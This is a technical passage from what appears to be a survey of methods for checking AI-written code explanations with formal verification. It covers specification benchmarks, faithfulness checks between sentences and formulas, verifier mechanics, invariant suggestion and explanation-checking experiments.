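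*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, with 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. For each problem, AI agents had to write one formula for the permitted inputs and another for the correct outputs, and could run Verus on sample cases as they worked. The researchers then ran the formulas on hidden tests, including inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs, and counted a problem as solved only if the formulas gave the right answer on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their formulas did not compile.

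The failed specifications left out assumptions about the input, rejected correct outputs, or accepted wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate such errors with the task of finding the *leftmost* position of a number in a sorted array. If a specification requires each element to be strictly greater than the previous one, it wrongly excludes arrays with repeated numbers. If it omits "leftmost", it accepts the position of any copy of the number.

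Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification, it had solved 153 in Python, so understanding the problem was often not the obstacle. All of these models have since been superseded, and current ones probably do better. The scores are also for whole specifications of competition problems, and a model would get a larger share of an explanation's many small claims right. But explanations of everyday code often lack the carefully stated input limits of competition problems.

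A syntactically valid assertion can still be false or too weak to detect a bug. Le-Anh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, to insert assertions into correct programs. It scored 0.90 for valid syntax, 0.63 for assertions that held when the correct program ran, and 0.26 for assertions that failed on broken versions of the program. A typical weak assertion was `len(intervals) >= 0`, which is true of every list.

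### Translating a sentence that may be false

A translator that can see the code may write a formula that fits the code instead of the sentence. This error occurred in the earlier example, where the explanation of `Max` described the result as the smallest element.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this problem with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. They gave models the requirement and the code without saying whether the code was correct. For some of the wrong programs, the models wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the bug, or that described what the code did instead of what the requirement demanded. More elaborate prompting, such as having the model work out the conditions from the requirement alone before it saw the code, did not fully solve the problem.

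It is safer to hide the method body from the translator and show it only names, types and documentation. A separate system can read the code and write the loop invariants, as long as it cannot edit the claims. A bad invariant can make a proof fail, but it cannot change what the claims mean.

Ambiguous sentences raise a similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that several earlier tools assume the sentence is true and choose whichever reading the code satisfies, which defeats the purpose of a check. Monty keeps the most plausible reading that the code satisfies and the most plausible that it violates, then prompts the user with a case where they differ. With Monty, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder translated 91.6% of the sentences in one dataset correctly, up from 75%, and 85% of those in a second dataset, up from 64%. The "user" in these tests was a program that had the right answer, so people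 would probably do somewhat worse.

### Which sentences can be formalized

The explanation of `Max` is unusually easy to translate. A longer explanation of the same method might contain all of these sentences:

| Sentence | Subject | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns the largest element" | Behaviour | Upper-bound and membership claims |
| "Does not change the array" | Effects | Unchanged claim |
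| "Callers must not pass an empty array" | Error cases | Precondition |
| "Looks at each element once" | Cost | Needs a definition of what to count |
| "Several threads can call it at the same time" | Concurrency | Needs a semantics with threads |
| "Reveals nothing about the array except its maximum" | Security | Needs a model of what an attacker can observe |
| "Meant for finding the best sales day" | Purpose | None |
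| "I used a loop because sorting would be slower" | Design reason | None for the reason; the comparison of speed needs a cost model |
| "The code is easy to follow" | Readability | None |

An ordinary contract can express an explanation's statements about behaviour, effects and error cases. Statements about resource use, concurrency and security can also become formal claims, but only after someone adds a model, and the choice of model can determine whether they are true.

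The description "looks at each element once" is false for `Max` if "looks at" means "reads from memory". `Max` considers each element once, but it reads an element a second time whenever that element becomes the new maximum, so it performs four reads on the three-element array [3, 7, 5]. The true claim is that `Max` performs at most 2n − 1 reads on an array of length n, and a verifier can prove this with a counter that exists only for the proof. A claim about running time in milliseconds would also require a model of the hardware.

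The semantics behind the `Max` contract assumes that nothing else changes the array during the call. With several threads, that assumption can fail. Suppose the array is [5, 9] and `Max` has just stored 5 in `m`. Another thread changes the first element to 10 and then the second to 1. `Max` then reads the 1 and returns 5, which was never the largest element. The sentence about threads is true only if no thread writes to the array during a call.

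Security claims often compare two runs. "Reveals nothing about the array except its maximum" means that runs on any two arrays with the same maximum look the same to an observer. This holds if the observer sees only the returned value. But `Max` does more assignments on [1, 2, 3] than on [3, 2, 1], so an observer who could measure its running time precisely might learn about the order of the elements. The checker's model of what an observer can see becomes part of the trusted base, and the reader should see it beside the result.

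Sentences about the code's purpose, the reasons for its design or its readability can't be checked against the program's semantics. The checker should keep these sentences and label each one "not checked", because deleting them would remove information that the supervisor may need. Replacing them with something easier to prove would be worse. A translator that is expected to produce a formula might turn "the code is easy to follow" into "the method has fewer than 20 lines", and the reader would then see a proof next to a sentence that nobody had checked. The translator must therefore be allowed to return no formula. Gordon and Matskevich's parser does so automatically when a sentence contains a word outside its vocabulary, but a language model needs explicit instructions and may not follow them.

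Before labelling a sentence, the checker should separate out any part that can be tested. In "I used a loop because sorting would be slower", a cost model can test the speed comparison but not the reason for the choice. For what remains, the checker can consult other records, comparing a statement of purpose with the user's original request, or a report of passing tests with the command log. Each sentence should have its own label, because a single "verified" mark at the top of the page would seem to cover the whole text. Errors are also common in unchecked sentences, as Bae and colleagues found in code summaries. If approving a program depends on an unchecked sentence, the supervisor has to investigate it in some other way.

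## Checking that a formal claim means what the sentence says

A verifier uses only the program and the formula, so its proof about `Max` does not depend on the words "returns its largest element". Proving that the sentence matches the formula would require translating the sentence into a second formula, and someone would have to check that translation too. With Gordon and Matskevich's fixed grammar, a person still has to check the word list.

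Some sentences also have more than one correct translation. Liu and colleagues note that people use "positive" to mean either above zero or at least zero, so x > 0 and x ≥ 0 can each be faithful to "x is positive". A check can therefore only gather evidence that a formal claim is faithful. The evidence can come from a language model's opinion, a second translation, a trusted reference or a person.

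### Asking a language model directly

The simplest check is to show a model the sentence and the formula and ask whether they mean the same thing. To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal text meant to express it. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from textbook-level programs that Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024) wrote for *Clover*, a system for checking AI-written code. The rest come from competition mathematics, with theorems stated in the proof assistants Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

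The unfaithful pairs contain *mutants*, copies with a small deliberate change. For the requirement "Swap two integers", one mutant adds a precondition that the first integer is 0. Another keeps the same contract but changes the English to "Assign the second integer to the first integer".

If a test contains only originals and mutants, a model could score well just by noticing which texts look edited. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 rewrites that keep the meaning, such as joining two postconditions with "and", and labelled them faithful. They kept a Dafny or Lean rewrite only if the software proved it equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used rules that are valid for any statement, such as replacing P with "not not P".

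Their score, *macro recall*, is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the model confirms and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it disputes. A model that always answered "faithful" would score 50. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. On the Dafny pairs, it disputed 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the cases in which the English was at fault. Amster and colleagues suspect that seeing the requirement biases the model, so that after reading a request to sort a list, it tends to read the formula as requiring sorting even when it doesn't.

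### Translating the claim back into English

The claimcheck tool splits the check between two models. The first translates the formal text into English without access to the requirement, a step called *informalization*. The second, the judge, compares this translation with the requirement and is not given the formal text.

In one of the Dafny examples, the method `remove_front` should remove the first element of an array and return the rest. Its contract requires a non-empty array and has the postcondition `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, where `c` is the returned array. A Dafny slice includes its start index but excludes its end index, so for [3, 7, 5] the contract specifies [3, 7] instead of the required [7, 5]. Dafny would therefore verify a method that removes the last element instead of the first. The postcondition should have been `a[1..] == c[..]`. Claude Haiku 4.5, working from the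 contract alone, described the result as "all elements except the last one". Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared this description with the requirement and disputed that they matched.

| Method (macro recall) | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct question with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
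| claimcheck, with the formal text also shown to the judge | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck's judge also has the list, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and it leaves a gain of 4.2 to 6.0 points. Most of that gain is a reduction in false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck disputed only 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 95.9% for the direct question with the list, so it missed almost three times as many. A false alarm costs somebody a second look, whereas a miss attaches a proof to a sentence that the proof does not support.

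The researchers also changed parts of the tool one at a time. Giving the first model the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The loss was entirely in the unfaithful pairs, which fits the suspicion that a model given the requirement will echo it in its description. Giving the judge the formal text lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, and removing the back-translation from that version lowered it by another 2.8 to 6.0. Taking some of the harmless rewrites off the list changed the score by at most 0.8 points, so the score did not come simply from looking up answers in the list.

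With a stronger judge, the advantage almost disappears. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 when asked directly and 92.2 to 95.6 with the list. Adding the back-translation changed the list scores by less than a point in every language. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much weaker judge, gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over the direct question. In three of the four languages, one direct question to Gemini beat claimcheck with Sonnet as the judge, so choosing a better model helped more than adding a step. However, these comparisons used the version of claimcheck that also gives the judge the formal text. The blind version did better with Sonnet, and the team did not test it with Gemini.

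The test may also be too easy to show differences between strong systems. 92% of the unfaithful statements in Isabelle and 83% of those in Rocq are plain negations of the original, and every contract or theorem is short enough to take in at once.

### Mixed results from other round trips

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, found that a round trip had a lower F1 score than a direct question. They tested both methods on Lean translations of problems from China's college entrance examination, using DeepSeek-V3 in every role. People had labelled each translation as right or wrong. The direct question had a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.85. The round trip had a precision of 93% but a recall of 50%, for an F1 of 0.65.

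The paper does not make clear which answer counts as positive. If it is "faithful", the round trip rejected half of the good translations but rarely accepted a bad one. If it is "inconsistent", the round trip accepted half of the bad ones. The first reading seems more likely, because the paper later describes wrongly accepted translations as false positives. It also fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that models comparing a back-translation with the original were too sensitive to differences in phrasing. The list of harmless rewrites in claimcheck addresses that problem. This list and the use of different models may each explain part of the disagreement.

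Yu and colleagues did better with a third method, LeanScorer. It splits a problem into premises and conclusions, rates the translation of each as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency, and rejects any translation with a major inconsistency. Its F1 was 0.92, but it occasionally accepted a vacuous statement whose conclusion was "True".

Monty, the Java tool from Liu and colleagues, also compares piece by piece. A model describes the formula in English, and a judge checks whether each clause of the description has a counterpart in the original sentence and vice versa. Monty averages eight of the judge's scores, which range from −1 to 1, and discards formulas that average below 0.6. In the list-insertion example, this removed the formula that wrongly excluded the position after the last element.

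However, the formula that crashed on `null` received a perfect score. Its description read "the element at that index equals the inserted element", which is also how most people would describe the correct formula. Translating a formula back into English can remove the difference the check is meant to detect.

Liu and colleagues compared several such judges by the probability that a correct formula scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, the direct question reached 0.622, a plain round trip 0.610 and Monty's comparison of clauses 0.659. All three are weak signals, and the plain round trip was again no better than asking directly. With GPT-5.5, 88.5% of first translations were correct, compared with 95.6% of the translations Monty returned after all its filters, including random tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were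 90.6% and 92.6%.

### Letting a solver compare two translations

Software can compare two formulas exactly, but not two sentences. Sun and colleagues use this in Clover, which runs six checks on a program's description, contract and code. One is ordinary verification of the code against the contract. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

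Their worked example is also an array-maximum method. From the description alone, GPT-4 wrote a contract that requires a non-empty array and guarantees that the result is in the array and at least as large as every element. Dafny proved this contract equivalent to the original. When GPT-4 rebuilds a description, a separate GPT-4 call is used to judge whether it matches the original. When GPT-4 rebuilds code, the tool runs the original and rebuilt versions on five inputs.

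The team tested Clover on 60 correct programs and four kinds of incorrect variant. In one kind, the contract and code were right but the description was wrong.

| Check (one attempt) | Correct programs accepted | Wrong descriptions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny verifies the code against the contract | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Rebuild the code from the contract | 53 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Rebuild the contract from the description | 51 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
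| Rebuild the description from the contract | 60 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Rebuild the description from the code | 58 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Rebuild the code from the description | 49 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

Clover accepted a program only if it passed all six checks. It rejected all 240 incorrect variants and accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when each check had ten attempts.

Rebuilding the contract from the description also rejected all 60 variants in which only the contract was too weak. The reverse check, in which GPT-4 compares two English texts, rejected only 24 of them because GPT-4 often overlooked missing information. But the formal comparison is strict partly because GPT-4 writes invalid Dafny, which fails the check whether or not the description is right. The second row shows how much such failures can matter. That check does not use the description, and its seven rejections of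 wrong descriptions match the seven correct programs it failed.

Clover also found errors that nobody had planted. It rejected 9 of 33 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Six of the nine were wrong, and in five of those the description contradicted the precondition. Clover is limited as a check on explanations because it needs a description that determines the output for every input. "Returns an element of the array" is true of `Max`, but code rebuilt from it could return any element, so Clover would probably reject the description.

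Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, start with only a sentence. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model translates the sentence into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English.
3. It translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 searches for a case in which the two formulas differ.

The test covered 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first. When a rule failed, the model identified the first faulty step and redid the work from there. After up to three rounds, 79% to 86% passed.

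One of the researchers then judged 25 of the first formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that had failed. Failure is weak evidence that the first formula is unfaithful, because the error may have entered at the second or third step. None of the 25 formulas was seriously wrong, so this sample can't show how many serious errors would pass.

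The method also misses an omission that both formulas share. Suppose the first translation of the explanation of `Max` drops "does not change the array". The English in step 2 will then omit it, so the second formula will too, and Z3 will find no difference. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Clover's formal comparison is less prone to this problem because the new contract comes from the original description, so an omission goes undetected only if both translations make it.

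A checker can report such disagreements next to the proof. *FCP* (2026), a protocol for checking AI-generated designs against their requirements, gives the verdict "proved-disputed" when a claim is proved but an independent reading of the requirement differs. It attaches the simplest behaviour on which the two readings differ, so a person can see what difference the choice of reading makes.

### Comparing with a reference specification

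If a correct formal version already exists, a new one can be checked by comparing the two mathematically. *CLEVER* (2025), a set of 161 programming problems in Lean, requires a model to write a specification from an English description and then prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. *VERINA* (2025) also compares new specifications with references, but uses tests when its prover cannot settle the comparison.

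*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions, so a model could write a reasonable specification and still fail.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own specifications for 157 problems to be valid readings of the English, but it could prove only 56 equivalent to the reference. When asked to write every admissible reading of the 105 unmatched problems, it produced 290 candidates, of which 15 matched a reference. Equivalence can also be vacuous, since two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent.

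Even a perfect reference would not help a supervisor check a new explanation, because whoever wrote the reference for each sentence would already have done the translation that needs checking. VERINA objects to CLEVER on similar grounds, arguing that developers who already had a correct specification would simply use it. References are useful for measuring how often a translator makes mistakes, before anyone relies on it for sentences that have no reference.

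### Asking a person

The person who wrote a requirement knows what it was supposed to mean, so some tools ask that person to check the translation. *nl2spec* (2023), which translates English into temporal logic, shows which part of the sentence produced each part of the formula. For "every request eventually gets a reply", it might pair "eventually gets a reply" with the part of the formula that requires an eventual reply. Users can add, edit or delete these pairs without rewriting the whole formula. *nl2spec* reports a user study and concludes that people could use the tool efficiently on ambiguous text. Users still have to read fragments of logic, however.

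Examples are easier to judge. Amster and colleagues describe ARTEMIS as showing the user sequences of events on which candidate formulas differ, and the user accepts or rejects each sequence. The same approach could work for the faulty upper-bound claim that skipped position 0. A solver comparing that claim with the correct version could produce the array [9, 2] and the result 2. A user who doesn't know Dafny could still see that 2 is not the largest element.

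This works only if one of the candidates is right. If every translation skips position 0, the solver finds no difference and the user never sees a question. Monty shows the user a question only when one plausible formula passes its tests and another fails. In its main experiment of 416 sentences, this produced only nine cases per model in which one of the two formulas was correct. The restriction saves the user time, but it also excludes pairs of formulas that differ in meaning when both are true of the code.

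### From requirements to explanations

The studies started from requirements or problem statements, so it is an inference that these checks also apply to explanations an AI system writes after the code. The comparison should still work, since claimcheck, for instance, needs only a sentence and a formula, whichever came first. The closest evidence is the pairs in which the contract was right and the English wrong. A translator that copies the code's behaviour into the formula would produce the same kind of pair, as in the explanation that called the result of `Max` the smallest element.

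False sentences may be harder to translate, though. Liu and colleagues tested 66 assertions that they had deliberately made wrong or misleading. gpt-oss-120b's first translation was correct for 54.5% of these, compared with 85.3% in the main experiment. For Qwen2.5-Coder the figures were 16.7% and 75.0%. The researchers suggest that models are biased towards assertions that look valid. If newer models share the bias, translation errors will be most common in the false sentences that a supervisor most needs to find.

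The model that describes the formula should therefore receive neither the explanation nor the method body. Amster and colleagues removed the bodies from their Dafny examples so that a judge could not infer the intent from the implementation. Method names can also reveal the intent. Sun and colleagues renamed methods to `foo` before asking GPT-4 to rebuild code from a contract, and a checker could rename `Max` in the same way.

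An explanation is also longer than the single contracts in these tests, and its claims can depend on one another, as those about `Max` do. So after checking each sentence, the judge should compare the whole explanation with a description of all the formal claims together.

When the formula and the sentence differ in meaning, a judge that reports which is stronger preserves results that would be lost if it reported only a mismatch. If the formula is stronger, a proof of it still shows that the sentence is true. If the formula is weaker, a proof leaves part of the sentence unchecked, but a refutation still shows that the sentence is false. An extra precondition makes a claim weaker because the claim then covers fewer inputs. For example, proving the contract for swapping two integers when the first is 0 does not show that the method swaps 3 and 7, but a counterexample to the contract would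 refute "swaps two integers".

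## Verifying the claims against the program

To check a formal claim about `Max`, a verifier converts the program and the claim into a finite list of logical formulas called *verification conditions*. If every formula is true for all values of its variables, the claim is true of the program. This lets the verifier settle a claim about infinitely many arrays, which it couldn't do by running the method.

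### From program to formulas

The earlier proof of `Max` had three steps: entry, preservation and exit. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, write them for any loop as P ⇒ I, {I ∧ B} S {I} and I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q, where P is the precondition, I the invariant, B the loop condition, S the loop body and Q the postcondition. To write them out for `Max`, let n be the length of the array, and let Inv(m, i) stand for the loop's three invariants together: 1 ≤ i ≤ n, no element before position i exceeds m, and some element before position i equals m. The verifier then produces four formulas:

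```
Entry:         n > 0  ⇒  Inv(a[0], 1)
Preservation:  Inv(m, i) ∧ i < n ∧ a[i] > m  ⇒  Inv(a[i], i + 1)
               Inv(m, i) ∧ i < n ∧ a[i] ≤ m  ⇒  Inv(m, i + 1)
Exit:          Inv(m, i) ∧ i ≥ n  ⇒  upper bound ∧ membership
```

The method sets m to `a[0]` and i to 1 before the loop, so the verifier substitutes those values into the invariant to get the entry formula. The precondition rules out an empty array, for which 1 ≤ i ≤ n would be false.

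For preservation, the verifier works backwards from the end of the loop body. The last statement adds 1 to i, so Inv(m, i + 1) must be true just before it. The `if` above it either replaces m with `a[i]` or leaves m unchanged, which gives one formula for each case. The exit formula adds that the loop condition is false.

The loop and the assignments have now disappeared, leaving only logic and arithmetic about an array. Dafny adds smaller formulas for array bounds and termination.

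A solver such as Z3 tests each formula by looking for values that make the left side true and the right side false. For the upper-bound part of the first preservation formula, a counterexample would be a position k ≤ i with a[k] > a[i]. If k < i, the invariant gives a[k] ≤ m, and m < a[i], so a[k] < a[i]. If k = i, the counterexample would require a[i] > a[i]. Neither case is possible, so this part is true for every array.

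This argument used the invariant for one position, k. The solver has to find such positions itself, and in a larger program it may try many useless ones and run out of time.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

If the solver shows that no values break any of the formulas, the verifier has proved the claim. If it finds values that break one, the claim may still be true.

This happens when Dafny rejects the correct `Max` after someone deletes the upper-bound invariant. The exit formula fails, and the solver can return the array [3, 7] with i = 2 and m = 3 as a counterexample. These values satisfy the remaining invariants, but `Max` never reaches them because it has already set m to 7 when i reaches 2, so the counterexample shows a gap in the proof rather than an error in the code.

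A checker can tell the difference by running the program on the array the solver found. The correct method returns 7 for [3, 7], so the claim remains undecided. If the code contained `a[i] < m` instead of `a[i] > m`, it would return 3 for the same array, which would refute the claim "returns its largest element".

The checker should present the sentence the supervisor reads differently for each of the three verdicts. If the verifier proves the claim, the checker can mark the sentence "proved", but it should print the conditions of the proof next to it. These include the precondition, such as "for non-empty arrays", and any unproved contract for a function the program calls.

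A refuted sentence should stay on the page, marked as false, with the counterexample written as an ordinary example, such as "For [3, 7, 5] the method returns 7, not 3." The sentence may describe what the user asked for, in which case the code is wrong, and the AI system would hide the bug if it showed only a corrected sentence. The corrected sentence would also need a new translation and a new proof.

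A sentence that the checker can't decide should be labeled "not decided", and the supervisor should trust it no more than they would have without the checker. A separate label, "not checked", is for sentences with no formal version. More time or a better invariant may still settle an undecided claim.

### Finding the missing invariant

Language models can suggest invariants. The verifier checks each suggestion, so a bad one wastes time but can't make a false claim pass. *LEMUR* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2024) illustrates this with a program in which x starts at 0 and a loop adds 4 on every pass. The claim is that x never equals 30. This seemingly trivial example is adapted from a problem that 19 of the 24 tools in a verification competition failed on.

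Lemur prompts a GPT model for a property that might help prove a claim about the program. It then uses a verifier to check whether the claim follows when the property is assumed. If it does, Lemur uses the verifier to try to prove the property itself.

| Suggested property of x | Does the claim follow from it? | Is it true on every pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Undecided, since 30 is even too | Yes |
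| Leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 | Proved | Refuted, since x starts at 0 |
| Divisible by 4 | Proved | Proved |

Only the last suggestion gives a complete proof. The second would also rule out 30, but it is false. A system that skipped the final column would have accepted a proof that relied on it.

Wu and colleagues tested Lemur on 47 short C programs, chosen because two leading verifiers, ESBMC and UAutomizer, had failed to solve them in ten minutes. With GPT-4, Lemur solved 25 of them in up to 15 minutes each, while each verifier alone solved one. Because of how the programs were chosen, this comparison exaggerates Lemur's usual benefit. The researchers also report that Lemur did not yet help much with complex properties of real C libraries.

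Wei and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea on 866 competition programs averaging 52 lines. Their system sends both questions to UAutomizer in parallel. If the verifier finds a violation while assuming the suggested property, the claim is false, because an assumption can only remove runs of the program. If the verifier proves the suggested property, its answer to the other question stands. Otherwise the result is undecided.

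Suggestions from GPT-5.2 mostly saved time. With a 60-second limit, they let the system solve 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone, but with a 500-second limit the difference was one program.

The researchers also read 50 attempts that had timed out. Only seven of the suggested invariants were wrong. In 23 cases the model had repeated the claim exactly or almost exactly, nine suggestions were trivial, and five were strong but the verifier still failed. In the other six cases, the claim itself was false. An undecided result is therefore usually not a reason to think a claim is false, but about one timeout in eight in this sample involved a false claim. The share could be higher or lower for AI explanations, depending on how many of their claims are false.

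### Cheaper checks

Weaker methods can still provide some information about an undecided claim, and a project may prefer them if proofs cost too much.

| Method | What it covers | What a pass means for "returns its largest element" |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assertion | The runs that people happen to make | True on those runs |
| Property-based testing | Many automatically generated inputs | True for the generated arrays |
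| Bounded model checking | Every input up to some size | True for every array of up to, say, ten elements |
| Static analysis | All runs, in simplified form | Depends on what the simplification keeps |

**Runtime assertions** need no proof, but someone has to supply an input that exposes the error. For the faulty version of `Max` that starts with m = 0, such an input is an array with only negative numbers.

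**Property-based testing** generates the inputs automatically. *Escaping Isla Nublar*, from the research company Galois, describes CNnotator, a tool that works out how C programs use memory. C does not stop a program from using memory it has already released, and such mistakes cause many security bugs. For each function in a project, a language model writes a candidate specification of which memory the function needs and which it hands back, using CN, a specification language for C. The CN tool then sets up memory that satisfies the precondition, runs the function and checks at every stage that it handles the memory correctly. If the check fails, the model can try again.

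OpenAI's o3 wrote annotations that passed for 28 of 31 functions on the first attempt, and for all but one within three attempts. Annotations from the older GPT-4o passed for 65% of functions on the first attempt. CN can also prove annotations, but Galois used only its tests because proofs would have required the model to write loop invariants too.

CNnotator can fail because the function is safe but impossible to describe in CN, because the model did not find a valid annotation that exists, or because the code is unsafe. It tries to identify the third case, the only one in which the code is at fault, and explains the fault in a separate file so that the user can fix it. A checker that fails to confirm the claim "releases the buffer exactly once" would have to make the same distinction before reporting the claim to a supervisor as false.

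**Bounded model checking** copies the loop body a fixed number of times and gives the resulting loop-free program to a solver. It needs no invariant and covers every possible value of the elements. One copy is enough to catch the version of `Max` that starts with m = 0, because that version returns 0 for [−4]. But if the code stopped after the tenth element, a check of arrays with up to ten elements would miss the error.

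The technique of *k-induction* can sometimes remove the bound. It checks that the claim holds for the first k passes, and that whenever the claim holds for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the verifier of that name, invariants are the main bottleneck for this technique too, because some true claims fail the second check unless an invariant supports them. Researchers have connected ESBMC to language models that propose invariants. The solver keeps the valid ones and returns the others to the model for revision.

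**Static analysis** calculates approximate facts about all runs at once. An analyser that records only the range of each variable can find that i stays between 1 and the length of the array, which is enough to prove that `Max` never reads outside the array. But the analyser doesn't record how m relates to the elements, so it can't prove either part of "largest element".

An AI model can also be asked to judge the claim. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models followed a structured template for reasoning about code in prose, without running it. They judged whether two patches to real projects were equivalent with 93% accuracy, and correctly answered 87% of the questions in *RubberDuckBench*. That may be accurate enough to decide which sentences to check more closely, but at 93% accuracy about seven in 100 verdicts are wrong, and a supervisor who sees only the verdicts can't tell which.

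### Explanations of decisions under chance

People may want to know why a program chose a particular action in an uncertain environment. Suppose a robot crosses a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands on the intended square with probability 0.8. An AI system explains, "It went up because moving right could lead to a dead end." This explanation includes the claim that the environment has a certain property, which is that moving right could take the robot to a square from which it can't reach the goal.

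If the environment has finitely many states, a *probabilistic model checker* can examine all of them and calculate the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each. A dead end is a state where that probability is 0. This method requires no invariant and covers runs of any length.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used this method to grade language models in seven small environments, including grids, a river-crossing puzzle and a stock market. The questions included which action was best in a given state, which of two states was safer, and whether a group of states contained a dead end. Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 43%, compared with 51% for random answers.

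The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored as it did partly because the researchers favoured difficult cases, such as two states with nearly equal probabilities. On randomly chosen states, it scored 55%, about the same as guessing.

These tests covered the facts an explanation would depend on, not complete explanations, and they concerned the best possible behaviour in each environment rather than a particular program's behaviour. A model that can't identify which squares are dead ends can't reliably explain a robot's route, but one that can may still give the wrong reason for it. The method also requires a formal model of the environment, which often doesn't exist outside such test cases.

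### Checking an explanation's reasoning

The closest experiment to the subject is the one by Sistla and colleagues, who started with free-form explanations of real code. They count an explanation as correct if two implications hold:

1. code semantics ⇒ the agent's claims
2. the agent's claims ⇒ the verification condition

The first means that everything the agent asserts is true of the code, and the second means that those assertions are enough to support the agent's conclusion. Here, unlike above, "verification condition" refers to the conclusion itself.

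The first test used 20 bugs from internal software projects. In each case, a monitoring tool had caught a program using an uninitialized value. An agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash explained the cause of each bug five times, and a human expert judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid.

To check an explanation, a language model first extracted a trace, meaning the lines of code through which the bad value had passed. It then rewrote the trace as logic facts in a language called Datalog. One set of facts included these three, shown here with shortened file paths:

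```
uninitialized("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375).
flow("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375, "buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538).
uses("buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538).
```

They mean that `data_` is uninitialized at line 375 of one file, its value reaches `buffer` at line 2538 of another, and the program uses `buffer` there. A rule engine searched for such a chain from an uninitialized value to its use. It returned "yes" if it found one and "don't know" otherwise.

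After one extraction, the engine confirmed only 18 of the 88 valid explanations, mainly because the model left out facts that were in the explanations. When the researchers ran the extraction five times and combined the facts, the engine confirmed 36 explanations, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. It never confirmed any of the 12 invalid explanations.

The appendix reports that repeating the formalization step with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, confirmed 27 explanations after a single extraction, 50% more than before. Most valid explanations still went unconfirmed, so in this experiment a "don't know" result reflected the quality of the translation more than that of the explanation.

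Combining several extractions can introduce false facts that the formal check misses, although Sistla and colleagues expected it to catch inconsistencies from the later extractions. The rule tests only whether a chain exists, so an additional fact can complete a chain but never break one. If the model had invented the `flow` fact above, the engine would still have returned "yes".

The researchers left the first implication unchecked, so a "yes" means that an explanation supports its conclusion, not that its facts match the code. The paper suggests that a compiler or an analysis tool such as CodeQL could supply the true facts for comparison.

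### Two readings of the same code

The second test used 20 questions about whether a code change preserved behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question and collected the relevant code. A language model then translated that code into facts about both versions, and the engine checked whether every important variable ended with an equivalent value in both. The facts came from the code rather than the agent's prose, so the test compared the agent's answer with another reading of the same code.

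| Agent's answer | Engine agreed | Engine disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right (12) | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong (8) | 2 | 6 |

In one of the six errors the engine caught, the original code requested memory and recorded its size only if the request succeeded. The new version recorded the size before checking. The agent labeled the two versions equivalent on the assumption that the calling function would handle a failed request. The engine reported a difference because the size assignment depended on the check only in the original.

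The engine caught six of the agent's eight errors, but it answered "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 questions, and a checker that always gave that answer would have caught the same six. It recognized three of the eight equivalent pairs. For example, it rejected a `switch` statement rewritten as an equivalent `if`–`else` because the facts could not express why the two were the same. The engine missed the other two errors because the agent had not retrieved all the relevant code, which left the same gap in the engine's facts.

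The researchers chose the questions by hand and picked 15 of them because their set of facts could capture the code. On ordinary code, the engine would probably reject correct answers more often.

### Checking every step

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, check each claim against the semantics and also check how the claims combine. But the model has to write its argument in a fixed format, and the researchers use only short programs in two small languages they designed.

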